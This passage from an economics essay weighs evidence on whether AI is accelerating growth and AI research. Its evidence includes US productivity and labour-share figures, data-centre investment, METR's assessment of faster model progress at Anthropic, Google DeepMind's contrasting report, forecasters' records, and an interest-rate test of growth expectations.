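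| Robots at a constant price slowly displace workers | Labour's share of income | Only 2.9% fifty years after robots begin to pay |
| AI research automates itself | Speed of AI research | Little change until the last few years |

### Productivity

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the last four quarters it rose 2.4%, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. The 4.9% rate looks like the second row of the table, but it shows what would happen if one quarter's growth continued for a year.

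Quarterly figures also change a lot after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated 3.6% for the same quarter, compared with the latest figure of 4.9%. A year earlier, its first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was 4.9%, which it later raised to 5.2%. It must have lowered that figure again since, because the latest 4.9% is the highest since 2020.

Averages over several years are more reliable. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. That is a real improvement, but AI could do little useful work for most of the years since 2019. One might expect robots to raise productivity in manufacturing first, but productivity there has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the past year.

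A rough calculation shows what such data can reveal. Suppose productivity growth typically strays 1.5 percentage points from its average in any one year. To distinguish two long-run rates with reasonable confidence takes about

(2 × 1.5 / difference between the rates)² years

Two years of data are enough to distinguish 4.2% growth from 2%, so current data are already evidence against Jones and Tonetti's fast path having begun. Distinguishing 2.3% from 2% takes a century, so the data can't yet show whether growth is on their slow path or AI is having no effect.

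### A construction boom or a productivity gain?

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it. According to the Epoch AI figures quoted earlier, investment in data centres had doubled to 1.4% of US GDP by early 2026. That increase can account for at most 0.7 percentage points of growth in total, and less after subtracting imported chips, which are not American output. To add another 0.7 points every year for a decade, this investment would have to reach 8.4% of GDP. Once spending levels off, even at a high level, it stops contributing directly to growth.

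Output per hour is an imperfect way to distinguish a boom from a productivity gain, because it also rises when each worker has more capital. If the capital share is 40% and a boom raises the growth of capital per hour from 3% to 4% a year, output per hour grows 0.4 percentage points faster even if technology doesn't improve. TFP growth is therefore the better test, but official TFP figures appear only once a year and also reflect changes in how intensively firms use their machines.

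The boom shows that some investors expect a lot from AI. Alphabet alone plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But total investment is far below the 24% of world output that the planner in *GATE* would have spent.

### Who uses AI?

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before.

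Adoption rates don't translate directly into growth, because a company that uses AI for one task counts as much as one that has rebuilt itself around it. Acemoglu's formula gives a sense of scale. If businesses with a quarter of national output used AI in a fifth of their tasks and cut the cost of those tasks by 15%, the total gain would be

0.25 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.75%

Spread over three years, that is a quarter of a percentage point a year. The 20% and 15% are only illustrative, but a gain of this size could easily be undetectable in the productivity figures.

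Revenue has grown much faster than adoption. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does. This is the Baumol effect in reverse. Once Anthropic has most of the revenue, the total can keep accelerating only if Anthropic's growth accelerates, so the data from then on will be the real test.

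### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the past year output per hour rose by 2.4%, but real hourly pay rose by only 0.7%. If the prices businesses charge rose as fast as consumer prices, that gap would have lowered labour's share by about 0.9 percentage points, compared with about half a point a year in the example of robots with a constant price.

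This is weak evidence of an acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, which use a different measure, the capital share has risen since 2000, but mostly before companies had useful AI. Income that doesn't go to workers also includes profits from market power, which don't depend on how many tasks machines perform. Nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7% over the past year, far too much for gradual automation to explain. A fall in labour's share that lasted for years and was largest where firms automated most would be much better evidence.

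### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In several models, AI research accelerates first, and the evidence of acceleration is stronger there. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

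METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models.

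The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, but that the internal models don't fit that account.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. At that share, AI would add about 0.7 times the old pace on the 1.9 estimate and about 0.3 times on the 1.4 estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

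Outsiders can't check the guess about causes because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it said this information could help other AI developers.

An earlier report shows why the missing evidence matters. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the report's private version, though Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning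 threshold.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in two steps. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better software and from more training compute:

pace of progress = growth of software efficiency + growth of training compute

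If training compute and software used to contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast to double their combined contribution. If compute used to contribute half as much as software, software must improve 2.5 times as fast.

In the second step, Cotra assumes that researchers and compute for experiments have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas formula, so the pace of software research rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace therefore takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times as much labour, then raises it to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

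Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which seems to match. But METR (2026) found in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. A speed-up in coding can also overstate the gain in useful output. One commenter on a post by Kwa considers researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If nothing can replace that work, even instant coding would at most double their useful output.

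The assessment is also relevant to Whitfill and Wu's question of whether researchers can make up for scarce compute. If they couldn't at all, no amount of AI labour would have doubled the pace. METR's result is therefore evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, provided that Anthropic's compute for experiments did not also start growing faster.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

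Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about its own work. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of research, although AI is taking over some parts of the work while people remain involved. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

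A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International reports that Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. Kavukcuoglu's remark is also compatible with the October finding, because AI could have supplied much of the extra research effort needed just to keep the pace steady. It would then be a major factor in progress without causing any acceleration.

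The two companies' results may also differ because the companies themselves differ, or because their indices do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates inputs (such as the use of AI agents), the research process, and outputs (such as experiments and capability scores). The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the speed of research, so the companies should be compared on capability scores. So far, no common test covers the unreleased models of all three companies.

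### What did forecasters expect?

AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The speed of research was also a surprise. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

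None of these misses concerned GDP. Economists who expect weak links to hold back growth can badly underestimate AI's progress and still be right about growth. Conversable Economist, for example, accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but expects only a modest effect on total growth for a decade or two. The productivity figures don't yet contradict that. But the misses weaken any growth forecast that relies on machines being slow to learn the remaining tasks.

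### The interest-rate test

Investors' expectations should show up in interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if people expected explosive growth, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. In the standard theory

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption

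where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Expecting human extinction would also raise rates, because there is no point in saving for a future one won't live to see.

Thirty-year US government bonds with protection against inflation yielded roughly 2.5% for much of 2025. With γ at one and impatience at 0.5%, that is what the formula gives for growth of 2%. Now suppose that investors think growth might jump from 2% to 30% in ten years' time and stay there for the remaining twenty years of the bond:

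| Probability of the jump | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 21.2% |

A real rate of 2.5% shows that investors are far from certain of an explosion, but it is very weak evidence about whether they give it a 10% chance. A bond pays a fixed sum, which is worth almost nothing to someone who has become 400 times richer, so its price depends almost entirely on the futures without an explosion. A 10% chance of an explosion would raise the rate by about 0.35 points, roughly as much as a 10% chance of extinction. Government borrowing or an investment boom could easily move rates by that much.

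The test has other problems. Workers who expect machines to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down even as average income rose sharply. Investors may also not have thought about explosive growth, and the record of AI forecasts is no reason to trust their judgement. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, whereas rising expectations of explosive growth should push yields up.

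### Why steady growth is weak evidence

An observation helps to decide between two theories only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that explosive growth will start after 2040 and a 70% chance that growth will stay steady permanently. If ordinary growth in 2026 has a 90% probability under the first theory and 95% under the second, observing it lowers the 30% only to 29%. The same observation is much stronger evidence against a theory that explosive growth should already have begun.

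Further measurements of AI research would settle more, and sooner. A single doubling of speed could be a rise to a new constant pace. If METR repeated its assessment in a year and again found twice the old pace, AI would be offsetting the faster depletion of easy ideas but not speeding up research any further. If it found four times the old pace without a matching rise in compute or staff, the increase would be hard to explain without a self-reinforcing loop. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

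For the wider economy, the pay of electricians, carers and others whose work AI can't yet do may be more informative than GDP. If their tasks are weak links, their pay should rise relative to that of people who do cognitive work. If robots then start to take over those tasks, the workers' relative pay should stop rising and then fall, perhaps years before growth reaches 30%.
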